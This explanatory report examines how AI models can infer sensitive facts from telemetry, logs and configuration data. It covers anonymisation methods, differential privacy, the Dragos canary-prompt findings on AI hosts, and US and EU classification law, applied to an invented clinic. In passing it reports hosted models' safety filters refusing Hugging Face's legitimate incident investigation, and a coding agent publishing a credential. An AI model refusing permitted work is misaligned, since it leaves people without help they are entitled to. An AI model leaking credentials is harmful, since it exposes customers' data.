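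Network engineers often want the codes that replace IP addresses to preserve the structure of a network. If two addresses start with the same k bits, a method called CryptoPAn gives them codes that also share their first k bits. Attackers can exploit this by visiting a site in an unusual pattern from a known address and finding that pattern in the released log. They then know the code for that address and how the codes for all neighbouring addresses begin.

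Even if nobody can break the code that stands for a patient, it still links that patient's visits. A colleague who saw the patient open the booking site at 09:14 can find that visit in the log and read every other line with the same code. The clinic could change the codes daily, but then its engineers couldn't tell whether yesterday's fault and today's affected the same patient.

Rounding timestamps protects patients less than it seems to. If the clinic rounds times to the hour and 400 of its 50,000 patients visit in a typical hour, one known visit gives 7 of the 15.6 bits needed to identify a patient, compared with 11.3 bits when the exact minute is recorded. A colleague who knows of three visits has up to 21 bits, which is probably still enough to identify the patient.

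Sampling protects less when the readings are correlated. For the weak signal, where a single reading gives an AUC of 0.55, keeping 25 of 400 independent readings lowers the AUC from 0.994 to 0.74. If the readings have a correlation of 0.05 with one another, the AUC falls only from 0.71 to 0.66. This may be why updating an iPhone's readings a twentieth as often barely affected SCAgent.

### How well do tools find sensitive fields in logs?

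A program has to find the sensitive fields in a log before it can replace them. Most log tools find them with regular expressions, patterns that engineers write by hand, such as four numbers separated by dots for an IP address. There is no standard set of patterns, even for IP addresses, and engineers often have to write new ones for each log format.

The tool *SDLog* instead learns to recognise sensitive fields from examples. Aghili and colleagues labelled every word in 32,000 lines from 16 public datasets, then trained CodeBERT, a small language model already trained on program code, to reproduce the labels. After further training on 100 samples from a new dataset, SDLog found 99.5% of the sensitive fields, with an F1 score of 98.4%.

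That result is impressive, but a busy system would still leak many sensitive fields. If it wrote 120 million lines an hour and one line in three contained a sensitive field, a tool that missed 0.5% of those fields would leave 200,000 in the log every hour. The test may also have been easier than a company's own logs. Programs produce most log lines from a limited number of templates. The median dataset had 50 templates, so 100 samples could include most of them. A software update that adds a new template would be a harder test.

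The labels depend on judgement. When two of the researchers first labelled the same templates independently, their agreement was modest (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), mainly because they disagreed about IDs and configuration details. After discussion, their kappa rose to 0.87 on a new sample.

*SDLog* looks for nine types of field and ignores times, response sizes and delays. Under its labels, none of the 75 templates in the HealthApp dataset contains anything sensitive, although that log records a phone user's step counts. In the clinic's log, a perfect version of the tool would remove the user number and the path but leave the time and size, which can still help someone guess who visited and which page they opened.

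No tool that labels each word separately can make telemetry safe to share, because the risk often comes from a combination of details. Aghili and colleagues identified 18 common log attributes, which can form 262,143 combinations, and the danger of each combination depends on what else the reader of the logs knows. *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs*, by the same group, acknowledges that little is known about which combinations could re-identify people.

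The usual way of scoring anonymisation hides this gap. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes a privacy measure that counts the sensitive fields left in each log message. A log with none left would get a perfect score even if a reader could identify every patient from the timestamps. *RedacBench* (2026) uses a better test for ordinary documents by checking whether a reader can still infer a sensitive fact after redaction.

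Larger models do not yet make redaction reliable either. *RedactionBench* (2026) tested redaction on 200 documents, not on logs. Leading models with access to tools did best, but their mean score was 0.71 on the benchmark's own scale.

### Adding up before collecting

If the clinic only wants to know how many patients had a booking fail, it does not need a line for each patient. Each patient's device could report a 1 for a failure and a 0 otherwise, and split the report between two servers run by different organisations. To send a 1, the device might pick the random number 734 for the first server and send 267 to the second. The two numbers add up to 1,001, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. Either number alone is random, so neither server can work out the report from the number it receives. Each server adds up the numbers from all devices, and only the two totals together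 give the number of failures.

This protects individual reports as long as the two servers do not cooperate, but the total is exact. If a group's count rises from 41 to 42 when one more patient joins, that patient's booking failed. Small groups are also exposed, since a count of zero reveals the answer for everyone in the group. Strava's merged map had a similar weakness.

### Differential privacy and randomised response

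Differential privacy deals with such comparisons by limiting how much one person's data can change a published result. A random procedure M satisfies it at level ε (epsilon) if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of possible results S and every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, no result can be more than e = 2.72 times as likely with one version of a person's data as with another.

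The simplest procedure of this kind is randomised response. A device that has to answer a yes-or-no question tells the truth with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = 1 the probability of a true answer is 0.731, and 0.731 is 2.72 times 0.269, so the limit holds exactly.

Suppose 10% of 10,000 devices have a certain feature switched on. The expected share of "yes" answers is

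0.10 × 0.731 + 0.90 × 0.269 = 0.315

The collector knows the two probabilities and can reverse the calculation:

true share = (share of "yes" − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269)

If 31.5% of devices answer "yes", the estimate is that 10% have the feature. Because the answers are random, this estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point and will usually fall between 8% and 12%. A single answer reveals much less. Someone who knows only that 10% of devices have the feature would put the probability at 23% for a device that answered "yes" and 4% for one that answered "no".

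The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of devices. With a million devices it is a tenth of a percentage point, but with 100 it is about ten points, as large as the share itself. Measuring rare features therefore requires very large groups. If one device in 10,000 had a fault, even ten million answers would give a standard error of three in 10,000, which is too large to detect the fault.

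A trusted collector can get a far more accurate count by adding noise only once, to the total. At ε = 1, a standard method gives an error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 devices, compared with 96 when each of the 10,000 devices adds its own noise. The collector has to see the true answers first, unless each device splits its report between two servers and the servers add the noise.

Google introduced a form of randomised response in its Chrome browser in 2014, and Microsoft later used one to collect telemetry from Windows. In April 2025 Apple described a newer use, to find out which prompts are popular in Genmoji, a tool that creates emoji with AI. Apple checks whether a particular phrase has appeared on the phones of users who share analytics, and the phones send randomised answers.

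### Daily reports use up the guarantee

The epsilons of separate reports add up. If a device answers the same question every day with fresh randomness at ε = 1, the total ε is 7 after a week and 31 after a 31-day month. If the true answer stays the same, a reader who goes by the majority of the device's answers is right 73% of the time after one day, 91% after a week and 99.7% after 31 days.

To keep the total at 1 for the month, the device would have to divide its allowance by 31. Each day's answer would then have only a 0.508 probability of being true, and the standard error for 10,000 devices would grow from one percentage point to 31, making the daily figures worthless.

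Google's system avoided some of this by having the browser remember its first randomised answer and reuse it. A reader who sees the same "yes" 31 times learns no more than from seeing it once. This works poorly for facts that change, because a new answer can reveal the change. A set of remembered answers can also identify a device, since 33 random ones would be enough to tell eight billion devices apart. To reduce this risk, the browser added a second layer of noise to each report.

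A company that advertises "epsilon 1" should state whether that figure applies to one answer, one day or everything it ever collects about a person.

### Why a better reader cannot break the guarantee

The limit in differential privacy applies to the probabilities of the results before anyone reads them, so it is the same for an engineer, a statistical classifier and any future AI model. Seeing a result can multiply a reader's odds that a patient has a condition by at most e^ε. Auxiliary data may change the odds beforehand, but neither it nor further analysis can raise this factor. Removing a list of fields gives no such assurance, because it relies on a guess about what readers can infer from the rest.

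The guarantee depends on the noise being unpredictable. If a program produced the noise with an old generator such as `lrand48`, which Claude recognised as the source of the elliptic-curve seeds, a reader could work out the noise and subtract it.

Differential privacy also allows inferences about groups, because it is designed to reveal facts about them. If the statistics show that most patients who visit a certain page at night are pregnant, a reader can apply this to a patient who never took part. An organisation has even less protection. If all 10,000 devices belong to one company, the result reveals the share running outdated software to within about two percentage points. Hiding the whole company at ε = 1 would require each device to report at ε = 0.0001, which would make the result useless. The guarantee also doesn't cover data outside the report, such as the IP address from which a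 device sent it.

### Sending logs to hosted models

An engineer who pastes the clinic's log into a hosted AI service gives a copy to everyone who handles the request. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) points out that personal data in a prompt also ends up in application logs and in the traces companies keep for debugging. Restricted data could so end up back in the clinic's own telemetry, which its policy labels "low".

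*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) tested what happens to prompts in transit. From July to November 2026, Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and login keys. The keys belonged to empty Amazon cloud accounts, and nobody else had reason to use them. If someone tried a key or opened a link, the team knew that a person or program had read that prompt.

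Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that attackers were stealing data from three companies that run AI models for others, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request the Dragos team sent to one host during a few short periods in late October, and they tested some of the keys in those requests within hours.

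Privacy settings did not prevent the theft. Many hosts offer "zero data retention", which means they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that some of the stolen requests had this setting. Other stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, so the attackers were probably copying requests as they arrived.

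Other leaks happened without a break-in. On a marketplace where sellers compete to process requests cheaply, some sellers switched on logging and tried the passwords they found. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. In one case, someone posted a link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team had sent it in a prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

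OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, responded by removing three hosts and withdrawing the zero-retention label from 125 access points. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) explains that some of these withdrawals were only precautions and that the tests found no breach of OpenRouter's own systems.

According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese AI company MiniMax said that its security monitoring had copied links from some forwarded requests into security logs and automatically opened some of the links. Some of these requests were marked for zero retention. The host's telemetry had therefore kept some content that customers expected it not to store. MiniMax said it had since deleted the links and had found no other disclosure of prompts or answers to third parties in the requests it checked.

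The test is strong evidence that outsiders can obtain logs sent to hosted models, because a log in a prompt is sent the same way as a planted key. It doesn't measure the probability of a leak, because the two million prompts did not go to two million independent hosts. It also can't detect anyone who reads a prompt without using the secrets in it. Keys attract thieves because they can be used immediately, but the test offers no evidence that anyone would bother to infer a patient's pregnancy from response sizes.

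Notices from other hosts confirm that the risk does not depend on one kind of attack. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how an AI agent published a credential for a store of customer prompts that the company had kept for software testing. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intruder who could have watched requests on one server, including those in the company's "confidential" mode. The incident also exposed two customers' access keys in logs.

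### Keeping the analysis in-house

The clinic can avoid these hosts by running an open model on its own machines. The cheapest complete computer among Dragos's examples costs $6,950, and for most teams Dragos considers self-hosting worthwhile only for their most sensitive work. The clinic would also have to accept weaker analysis. Lupinacci and colleagues compared local and cloud models on attack records and found that the local models performed worse.

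A local model may still be the only one available in an emergency. ZURB's *your vendors are uploading more than you think* describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, tried to use leading hosted models to analyse an attack on itself. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the investigators from attackers. The company instead used an open model on its own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

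Local analysis does not limit what the clinic's own staff can infer. A local agent with web search can also leak information through its searches, for example by looking up an internal hostname.

### What engineers lose when something goes wrong

Reduced telemetry is often good enough for routine work. Hourly counts of failed bookings for each department would show the clinic that something broke at three in the morning, and the vendor could raise an alarm without seeing any individual patient's visit. Finding the cause is harder, because the fault may affect only patients who opened two pages in a particular order, which the counts don't record.

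Security work suffers more, because an intrusion may consist of a few unusual lines on one machine. If the clinic kept a random 1% of its lines, it would have a 97% chance of losing all three lines left by a three-step attack. Differential privacy would be even worse for this purpose, because it is designed to make a single machine's contribution almost impossible to detect.

Removing fields can also destroy the meaning of those that remain. Lupinacci and colleagues give the example of a command that deletes everything in `/tmp/logs/`. The command may be routine cleaning or an attacker erasing evidence. File paths are among the nine types of field that *SDLog* looks for. With the path removed, an investigator would not even know that the command had deleted logs.

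The clinic could keep the full log on its own machines, restrict who can open it, and send the vendor only counts, but it would still have to decide when to delete the log. Lupinacci and colleagues cite industry reports that put the median time advanced attackers spend in a network before discovery at 100 to over 200 days. By those figures, deleting logs after 90 days would erase the first traces of at least half of such attacks. Keeping them for 200 days would preserve more evidence, but it would also give a dishonest employee or an intruder more than six months of each patient's visits to combine.

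## How do today's classification rules treat telemetry?

A classification scheme sorts information into levels by the harm its disclosure could do and sets handling rules for each level. The clinic's policy, with its three labels, is a small example. Whoever assigns a label has to judge what a reader could learn from the data. Official schemes differ on which reader to consider and whether to take into account what that reader already knows.

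### Low, moderate and high in US federal agencies

US federal agencies label their unclassified information according to NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), also known as FIPS 199. An agency separately rates the effect that a loss of confidentiality (outsiders see the data), integrity (someone alters or destroys it) or availability (the agency cannot use it) could have. The rating is low for a limited effect, such as minor financial damage; moderate for a serious one, such as significant harm to people; and high for a severe or catastrophic one, such as deaths.

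A companion guide from 2008, SP 800-60, suggests starting levels for common types of information. In its second volume, Stine, Kissel and colleagues (2008), in *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Information Systems to Security Categories*, give this rating for data from monitoring systems and networks:

`{(confidentiality, moderate), (integrity, moderate), (availability, low)}`

For each kind of loss, a computer system gets the highest level of any information on it. Its overall level then determines the minimum security measures it needs.

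If the clinic were a federal agency, its request log would therefore start at moderate for confidentiality. It could go higher, because Stine and colleagues tell agencies to consider rating monitoring data as high as the most sensitive information the system processes. This is stricter than the clinic's policy, but it addresses the risk that monitoring data could reveal a system's architecture and weaknesses to an intruder, rather than a risk to patients.

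Configuration data is harder to classify. The first volume of NIST's guide sets a minimum impact level of low for configuration settings, network access rules and password files. But FIPS 199 requires agencies to protect system information, such as routing tables and password files, at the level of the most sensitive user data on the system. A third provision, for "information management", covers coordinating data collection and storage and also starts at low. An official could defend quite different labels for the clinic's two configuration lines, depending on which provision seemed to fit.

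The guidance also contains two different ratings for the same telemetry. In one worked example, the managers of a power plant that supplies a large military base decide that disclosing the plant's live sensor data would do no harm. In a sample form for the same plant, they raise the data's confidentiality rating from low to moderate because an adversary could use the readings to infer what the base is capable of. They don't consider that inference in the worked example.

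### What the federal guide advises about aggregation

In a 2008 guide, NIST recognised that harmless data can become sensitive in combination. It distinguished large quantities of one type of information, which can reveal patterns and plans, from combinations of several innocuous types. Its example was commercial flight information that helps someone identify military transport aircraft. NIST also warned that "data aggregation and inference tools" were rapidly becoming more available and sophisticated.

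If an agency finds such a combination, it may need to rate the whole system higher than any single type of information on it. The guide does not explain how to find these combinations. It also leaves the ratings of the individual types unchanged, so anyone who receives a copy of the agency's log may have to discover the danger again. The guide reduces this problem by advising agencies to compare their combined ratings before connecting their systems.

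The levels measure how much harm disclosure could do, not how likely disclosure is, so an official cannot justify a low rating by arguing that the log is unlikely to leak. The effort needed to interpret the log may still affect its rating, because the standard refers to harm that "could be expected", and an official might not expect harm from data that takes a specialist weeks to understand.

Agencies should revisit their ratings at least every three years, or sooner if the system or the work it supports changes significantly. Changes outside the agency, such as new threats, may also require a review. Better inference methods could count as such a change, but the guide does not list them.

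NIST's working draft of its revision of the guide, *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), proposes that agencies give more attention to privacy when they assign levels. It defines personally identifiable information to include data that can identify someone when combined with other linkable information. The draft contains a new list of information types but no suggested levels for them, so it does not settle how agencies should rate monitoring data.

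### The compilation rule for national security information

A separate system covers information whose disclosure could damage national security. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) currently governs it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. The system labels information Confidential if disclosure could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

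Under section 1.7(e) of the order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship." That relationship must itself qualify for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

Suppose an air base keeps unclassified records of fuel deliveries, server maintenance and canteen orders that together show that a squadron leaves on a certain date. Officials could classify the set if disclosing the date would damage national security and no single record revealed it. They could not do so merely because the set was large. Under the order's general standards, what the records reveal together must also concern a listed subject, such as military plans, and an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify the information, the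 official must leave it unclassified.

The order covers only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, so it could not have stopped Strava from publishing its heat map. It also does not mention outside information. Officials can reasonably consider such information when they judge the damage, but section 1.7(e) concerns a relationship revealed by the compiled items themselves.

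### The dispute over mosaic reasoning

The Freedom of Information Act lets people request government records, but it exempts classified information. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the exemption requires that the information is "in fact properly classified", so a judge can examine the agency's decision. Agencies often defend such decisions with mosaic reasoning, arguing that an adversary could combine a seemingly trivial record with others they have already collected to learn something sensitive.

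The US Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The CIA wanted to withhold the names of institutions that took part in MKULTRA, its research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court agreed that someone familiar with the programme could often work out who the researchers were from the name of their institution. Similarly, a colleague who knows when a patient used the booking site has background knowledge that could help identify the patient.

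The argument has no obvious limit, because any fact might complete some mosaic and the agency can't know which other pieces an adversary holds. Outsiders can't easily disprove the claim either, because the evidence they would need is itself secret. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), the legal scholar David Pozen argued that judges had become too willing to accept such speculative claims, especially after the attacks of September 2001.

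Two appeals courts disagreed in 2002 about whether the government could close deportation hearings to the public. The government argued that terrorists could piece together the course of its investigation from details such as who had been arrested and how. The Third Circuit accepted this argument, partly because it thought judges were poorly placed to second-guess security officials. The Sixth Circuit objected that the same reasoning could be used to justify closing any public hearing, including criminal trials.

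Capable models give both sides of this dispute stronger arguments. Experiments such as matching film ratings show that scattered details can identify people, so critics can no longer accuse officials of imagining the danger. But if a model can extract something from almost any collection, officials can give a plausible reason to withhold almost anything. The compilation rule requires them to describe the damage, which is a weaker safeguard than requiring them to demonstrate the inference.

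### When does a log contain personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't cover processor load or most configuration settings, because they relate to machines, but it usually covers a log of people's visits, even one without names.

Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages that guide the interpretation of the law, a person is identifiable if the holder of the data "or another person" could identify them by means reasonably likely to be used. Relevant factors include cost, time, available technology and technological developments. The recital also treats records with a code in place of the name as personal data if additional information could link them to someone.

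The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, applied an earlier version of this test to website logs in *Breyer* (2016). The German politician Patrick Breyer objected to logs kept by federal government websites. The logs recorded the page or file requested, any search terms, the time, the amount of data transferred, whether the request had succeeded, and the visitor's IP address. They resemble the clinic's log, with an IP address in place of the user number.

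Breyer's IP address was dynamic, so his internet provider could assign him a new one each time he connected. Only the provider knew which customer had used the address. The Court nevertheless ruled that it was personal data for the website's operator if the operator had legal means of obtaining the missing information. German law appeared to offer such a means, since after a cyberattack an operator could ask the authorities to get the customer's name from the provider.

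The Court also said that identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in practice. The second condition is a legal version of the labour argument.

A log classified as personal data can still be legal to keep. The Court held in the same case that operators may have a legitimate interest in storing such data to keep their websites working. But they have to justify what they keep, protect it and tell visitors about it.

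The clinic holds the table that links user numbers to names, so its request log is personal data when the clinic holds it, whether or not an outsider could identify the users. The policy's description of the log as "operational data, no patient information" is therefore wrong under EU law, regardless of what AI models can infer from it.

### Ordinary data that reveals sensitive facts

The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of personal data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only under specific exceptions, such as explicit consent or medical care.

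In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court decided that this protection extends to facts someone can infer. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an official website published details that could include the name of a spouse or partner. A reader can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from that name. The Court held that publishing such names counts as processing sensitive data.

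Two later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of data from other websites, the Court held that visits to certain sites can reveal sensitive information, even if that information is incorrect. This matters for language models because they often infer the wrong gender or country. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court ruled that orders from an online pharmacy are health data even if the medicines need no prescription and are probably, but not certainly, for the customer.

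Under these rulings, a line showing that user 48213 opened a fertility department's page is probably health data. Response size is a less clear case, because a single reading only weakly suggests that a patient is in long-term treatment. The Court has accepted "a certain degree of probability" without giving a number. A very low threshold would make nearly every column of the log sensitive, which critics also see as the problem with mosaic reasoning, while a high threshold would exclude signals that become reliable when a reader averages hundreds of them.

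### Personal for one holder, but not for another

Unlike the clinic, the vendor does not have the table of names. The Court addressed this situation in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks in the EU, had asked former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which could not see the list linking the codes to people. Several commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

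The Court ruled that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The comments were personal data for Deloitte only if it could reasonably identify the people who wrote them, including by combining the comments with other information. But the SRB could identify those people, so it should have told them about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not the data was personal in Deloitte's hands. The case concerned the privacy law for EU institutions, which uses the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

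The clinic would therefore have to tell patients that its vendor receives the log, even if the vendor cannot name anyone. Passing data on can also change whether it counts as personal. In a 2023 case about the truck maker Scania, the Court held that a vehicle's identification number can be personal data for a recipient who can link it to an owner. The number is then also indirectly personal data for the company that supplies it.

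In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to reject the change, arguing that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would weaken protection. The existing definition applies unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt the change.

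The proposed wording would matter most for data that is sold or shared. A vendor that cannot identify the patients in a log could treat it as non-personal, even if a future buyer might be able to identify them using AI agents and better public records.

### Do cheap agents make identification "reasonably likely"?

Thees and colleagues argue that AI agents have shifted the line between anonymous and personal data. Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, whether data is anonymous depends partly on the cost, time and available technology for identifying someone, and their agents needed only minutes and a few dollars to process a location trace. Data that once fell outside the GDPR because identification took too much labour could fall within it today, even though the data itself is the same.

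The wording of the recital supports this argument. EU data protection authorities had already advised in 2007 that anyone who plans to keep data for ten years should consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth year. On this view, a company can't rely indefinitely on an assessment it made before capable agents existed.

The best reply is that a cheap method may not be one that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and it may not work on the data in question. Thees and colleagues describe the test as whether identification is "reasonably likely by any means", but under the recital, the means themselves must be reasonably likely to be used. A low price makes an attempt more likely, but someone would still need a motive and the necessary auxiliary data. The simulated traces in their study all came from one generator, which they had not statistically calibrated to real broker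 data, and the agents relied on Swiss registers and directories. They ran each case only once and warn that directory websites might block larger-scale searches.

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that a broad definition of personal data, combined with better analysis, could extend data protection law to almost all information. Organisations might then be unable to give the most dangerous data the attention it needs.

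Each side is right about different data. A detailed location trace that includes a home and a workplace is hard to call anonymous, because agents can name so many people from such traces. The clinic's log is much safer for an outsider to hold, unless it also contains search terms or reaches a buyer with matching records.

The test also works poorly when the reader is a criminal. Under *Breyer*, a method that the law prohibits does not count as reasonably likely, but the law did not deter the thieves who copied prompts from AI hosts. A company that relies on this exception to call its logs anonymous may leave them open to the readers most willing to misuse them. FIPS 199 avoids that problem because the federal guide tells agencies to consider what a malicious adversary could do.

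### The US rule on bulk sensitive data

A US Department of Justice rule, in force since April 2025, limits the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to "countries of concern" and to companies and people connected with them. It applies whether or not anyone can identify the people in the data. As issued, the rule lists China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

The rule applies once the data exceeds a certain quantity within twelve months:

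| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | More than 100 people |
| Precise location | More than 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | More than 10,000 people |
| Listed personal identifiers, in certain combinations | More than 100,000 people |

Above these thresholds, the rule covers the data even if the holder has anonymised, coded or encrypted it. According to the executive order behind the rule, this is because advances in technology and access to other large datasets increasingly allow these countries to re-identify people. The order also mentions their use of AI to analyse such data. The government therefore did not ask companies to estimate what a foreign intelligence service could work out from the data.

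A company generally may not sell the data to a covered buyer. It may hire a covered vendor if it follows security requirements meant to prevent the vendor from seeing data that it could link to people or decrypt with commonly available technology. That standard becomes stricter as the technology improves.

If the clinic were American and its monitoring vendor belonged to a Chinese company, a year of logs on 50,000 patients would be well above the threshold for health data. Replacing the user numbers with codes would not exempt the logs. The clinic could still dispute whether a numbered department page reveals anyone's health. Its processor load and configuration file would probably fall outside the rule, because they do not relate to individuals. The rule's list of identifiers includes IP addresses and device numbers, but the rule exempts certain network data that companies need to provide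 communications services.

The rule can restrict data that nobody could use to identify anyone, such as well-protected statistics on individual records. It also does not protect against a domestic reader, however capable.

### Who is the reader, and what happens when methods improve?

| Rule | Reader | Outside information | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199 and SP 800-60 | A malicious adversary of unspecified ability | Not addressed directly, though the guide warns about combining data | Review at least every three years, with no specific duty to test new methods |
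| Compilation rule | None named | Not mentioned | Periodic review of guidance, partly to find information that no longer needs protection |
| GDPR | The holder or another person, using means reasonably likely to be used | Counts if the reader can reasonably obtain it | Can change the legal status of data, with no fixed date for checking |
| US bulk data rule | Listed countries and those connected with them | One of the reasons for covering de-identified data | No relabelling needed for de-identified data above the threshold |

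The GDPR's coverage changes most directly with better methods, because data can become personal or sensitive without any change in the law. If researchers showed next month that response sizes reveal which patients are in long-term treatment, that column of the clinic's log might immediately become health data. But until somebody noticed, the label would still be "low" and the vendor would keep receiving its copy.

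## How should classification change when the reader is a capable model?

The clinic labelled its request log "low" because the log contains no names or medical notes. It could instead base each label on what a capable model can infer from the data, and review the labels as models improve. Parts of this proposal already exist in privacy guidance and in research on AI agents, but applying them to logs, metrics and configuration files is not established practice.

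### Existing proposals for judging data by inference

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends a similar test for data that an organisation wants to call anonymous. The "motivated intruder" test, as the ICO's *About this guidance* calls it, assesses whether someone who wants to identify a person in the data would probably succeed. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) describes such a test on search records anonymised under an EU competition law. The test followed the ICO's approach and an international standard, ISO/IEC 27559, which assumes a fairly competent adversary who has outside resources and is willing to make enquiries. A basic analysis under the standard does not assume that the adversary has specialist knowledge, which looks outdated if anyone can get much of a specialist's skill from an AI agent for a few dollars.

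Ko and colleagues propose that privacy tests of AI agents measure which identities an agent can infer, as well as what information it opens or discloses. Radway and colleagues suggest asking phone users for separate consent to access their raw data and to infer sensitive traits from it. Ideally, the phone would first show a preview of the inferences. After seeing what the models had inferred about them, 52% of participants said they would change how they grant permissions, though Radway and colleagues caution that some may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers.

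### An inference test in steps

The clinic would first list the facts it wants to protect, such as the name behind a user number, the department a patient consulted, whether a patient is in long-term treatment, which services the clinic has not yet announced, and which machine holds the medical records.

Next, the clinic would write down the reader's model, tools, budget for each case and auxiliary data. It should test both a stranger with web search and a colleague who knows when a patient used the site, because they have different auxiliary data. It might allow $10 and an hour, roughly four times what the agents in the Swiss location study needed per trace, to leave a margin for more determined readers. It should include outsiders even if it never publishes the log, because the log could be stolen. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security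 agency, reports that attackers already use AI to analyse the data they steal.

The reader then tries to infer the facts in cases where the clinic can look up the answers, such as the visits of 200 volunteers. The test itself could expose patients, so the clinic should run it on its own machines if it can, let a program score the guesses, and delete them afterwards. The clinic also needs to test the model at its best. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, suggests giving agents more computing time and choosing the best of several answers when evaluating them. Without such methods, the clinic could wrongly conclude that the data is safe because the model was poorly prompted.

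The score means little until the clinic compares it with chance. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, built this comparison into a test of AI assistants. The assistants wrote routine messages, such as hotel bookings, for invented users, and their stored data included records suggesting one sensitive trait. Another model read only the incoming request and the assistant's reply, and guessed the trait. The researchers repeated the experiment without the sensitive records and calculated

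leakage = share guessed correctly with the records − share guessed correctly without them

The results cover only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the trait. When told to protect privacy, three of the five assistants named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases, but the reading model could still infer it in 16.2% to 25.2% of cases after the subtraction. The model had three guesses for each of five replies, and one correct guess was enough. With a single guess per reply, leakage was 13.0% to 21.0%. For example, a request for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast suggests diabetes without mentioning it. A filter that searched only for the names of conditions would have missed nearly all of this leakage.

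The clinic should also compare the model with a simpler method, such as a database query or a conventional classifier, using the same auxiliary data. If the simpler method does as well, keeping AI away from the log won't protect anyone, and the clinic has to restrict human readers too. If only the model succeeds, limiting its tools may help for a while.

The clinic should count wrong answers separately from cases where the reader declines to answer, because a wrong answer can harm the person it names. It should then adjust the count of wrong answers for how common each fact is among real patients.

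Finally, the clinic sets a label according to the harm that the successful inferences could do. The label should also state who may read the data, what they may not combine it with, and when to test again:

`label=restricted readers=on-call not_with=appointments retest=2027-06-01`

### Which labels would change at the clinic?

These results are illustrative, because the clinic is invented and the labels come from arithmetic and judgement, not from an experiment.

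Suppose a colleague knows the minute of one visit, when twenty of the 50,000 patients were on the site. Choosing among those twenty gives a 5% chance of finding the right user number. A second known minute would usually settle the matter. If visits are independent, the expected number of other patients who were online at both times is

49,999 × (20/50,000)² = 0.008

The colleague could do this with a spreadsheet filter, so the log needs a stricter label whether or not they have a capable model. A stranger with web search would probably identify almost nobody, but could still see that user 48213 opened a particular department's page.

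| Data | Current label | Illustrative new label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly processor load | Low | Low | Shows little beyond how busy a machine was |
| Full request log | Low | Restricted | Links each patient's visits to departments |
| Daily counts by department, without small groups | Low | Low | Contains no individual histories |
| Hostname of the records database | Low | Internal | Points an intruder to the medical notes |
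| Switch for the fertility form | Low | Internal until launch | Suggests an unannounced service |
| Log of a break-in | Low | Restricted to the response team until repairs are complete | Shows which defences failed |
| Request log with appointment list | No rule | Only with approval | Puts names to user numbers |

The monitoring vendor would therefore receive daily counts instead of the full log. If the clinic wanted to share the response sizes separately, it would first need to test whether they distinguish patients in long-term treatment. Until then, "internal" would be a cautious label for them.

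### Granting access by combination

The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. At the clinic, an agent could still read the whole request log, because the log is labelled "low". The guidance contains no method for deciding whether a log is sensitive, so it protects sensitive logs only if they are labelled correctly.

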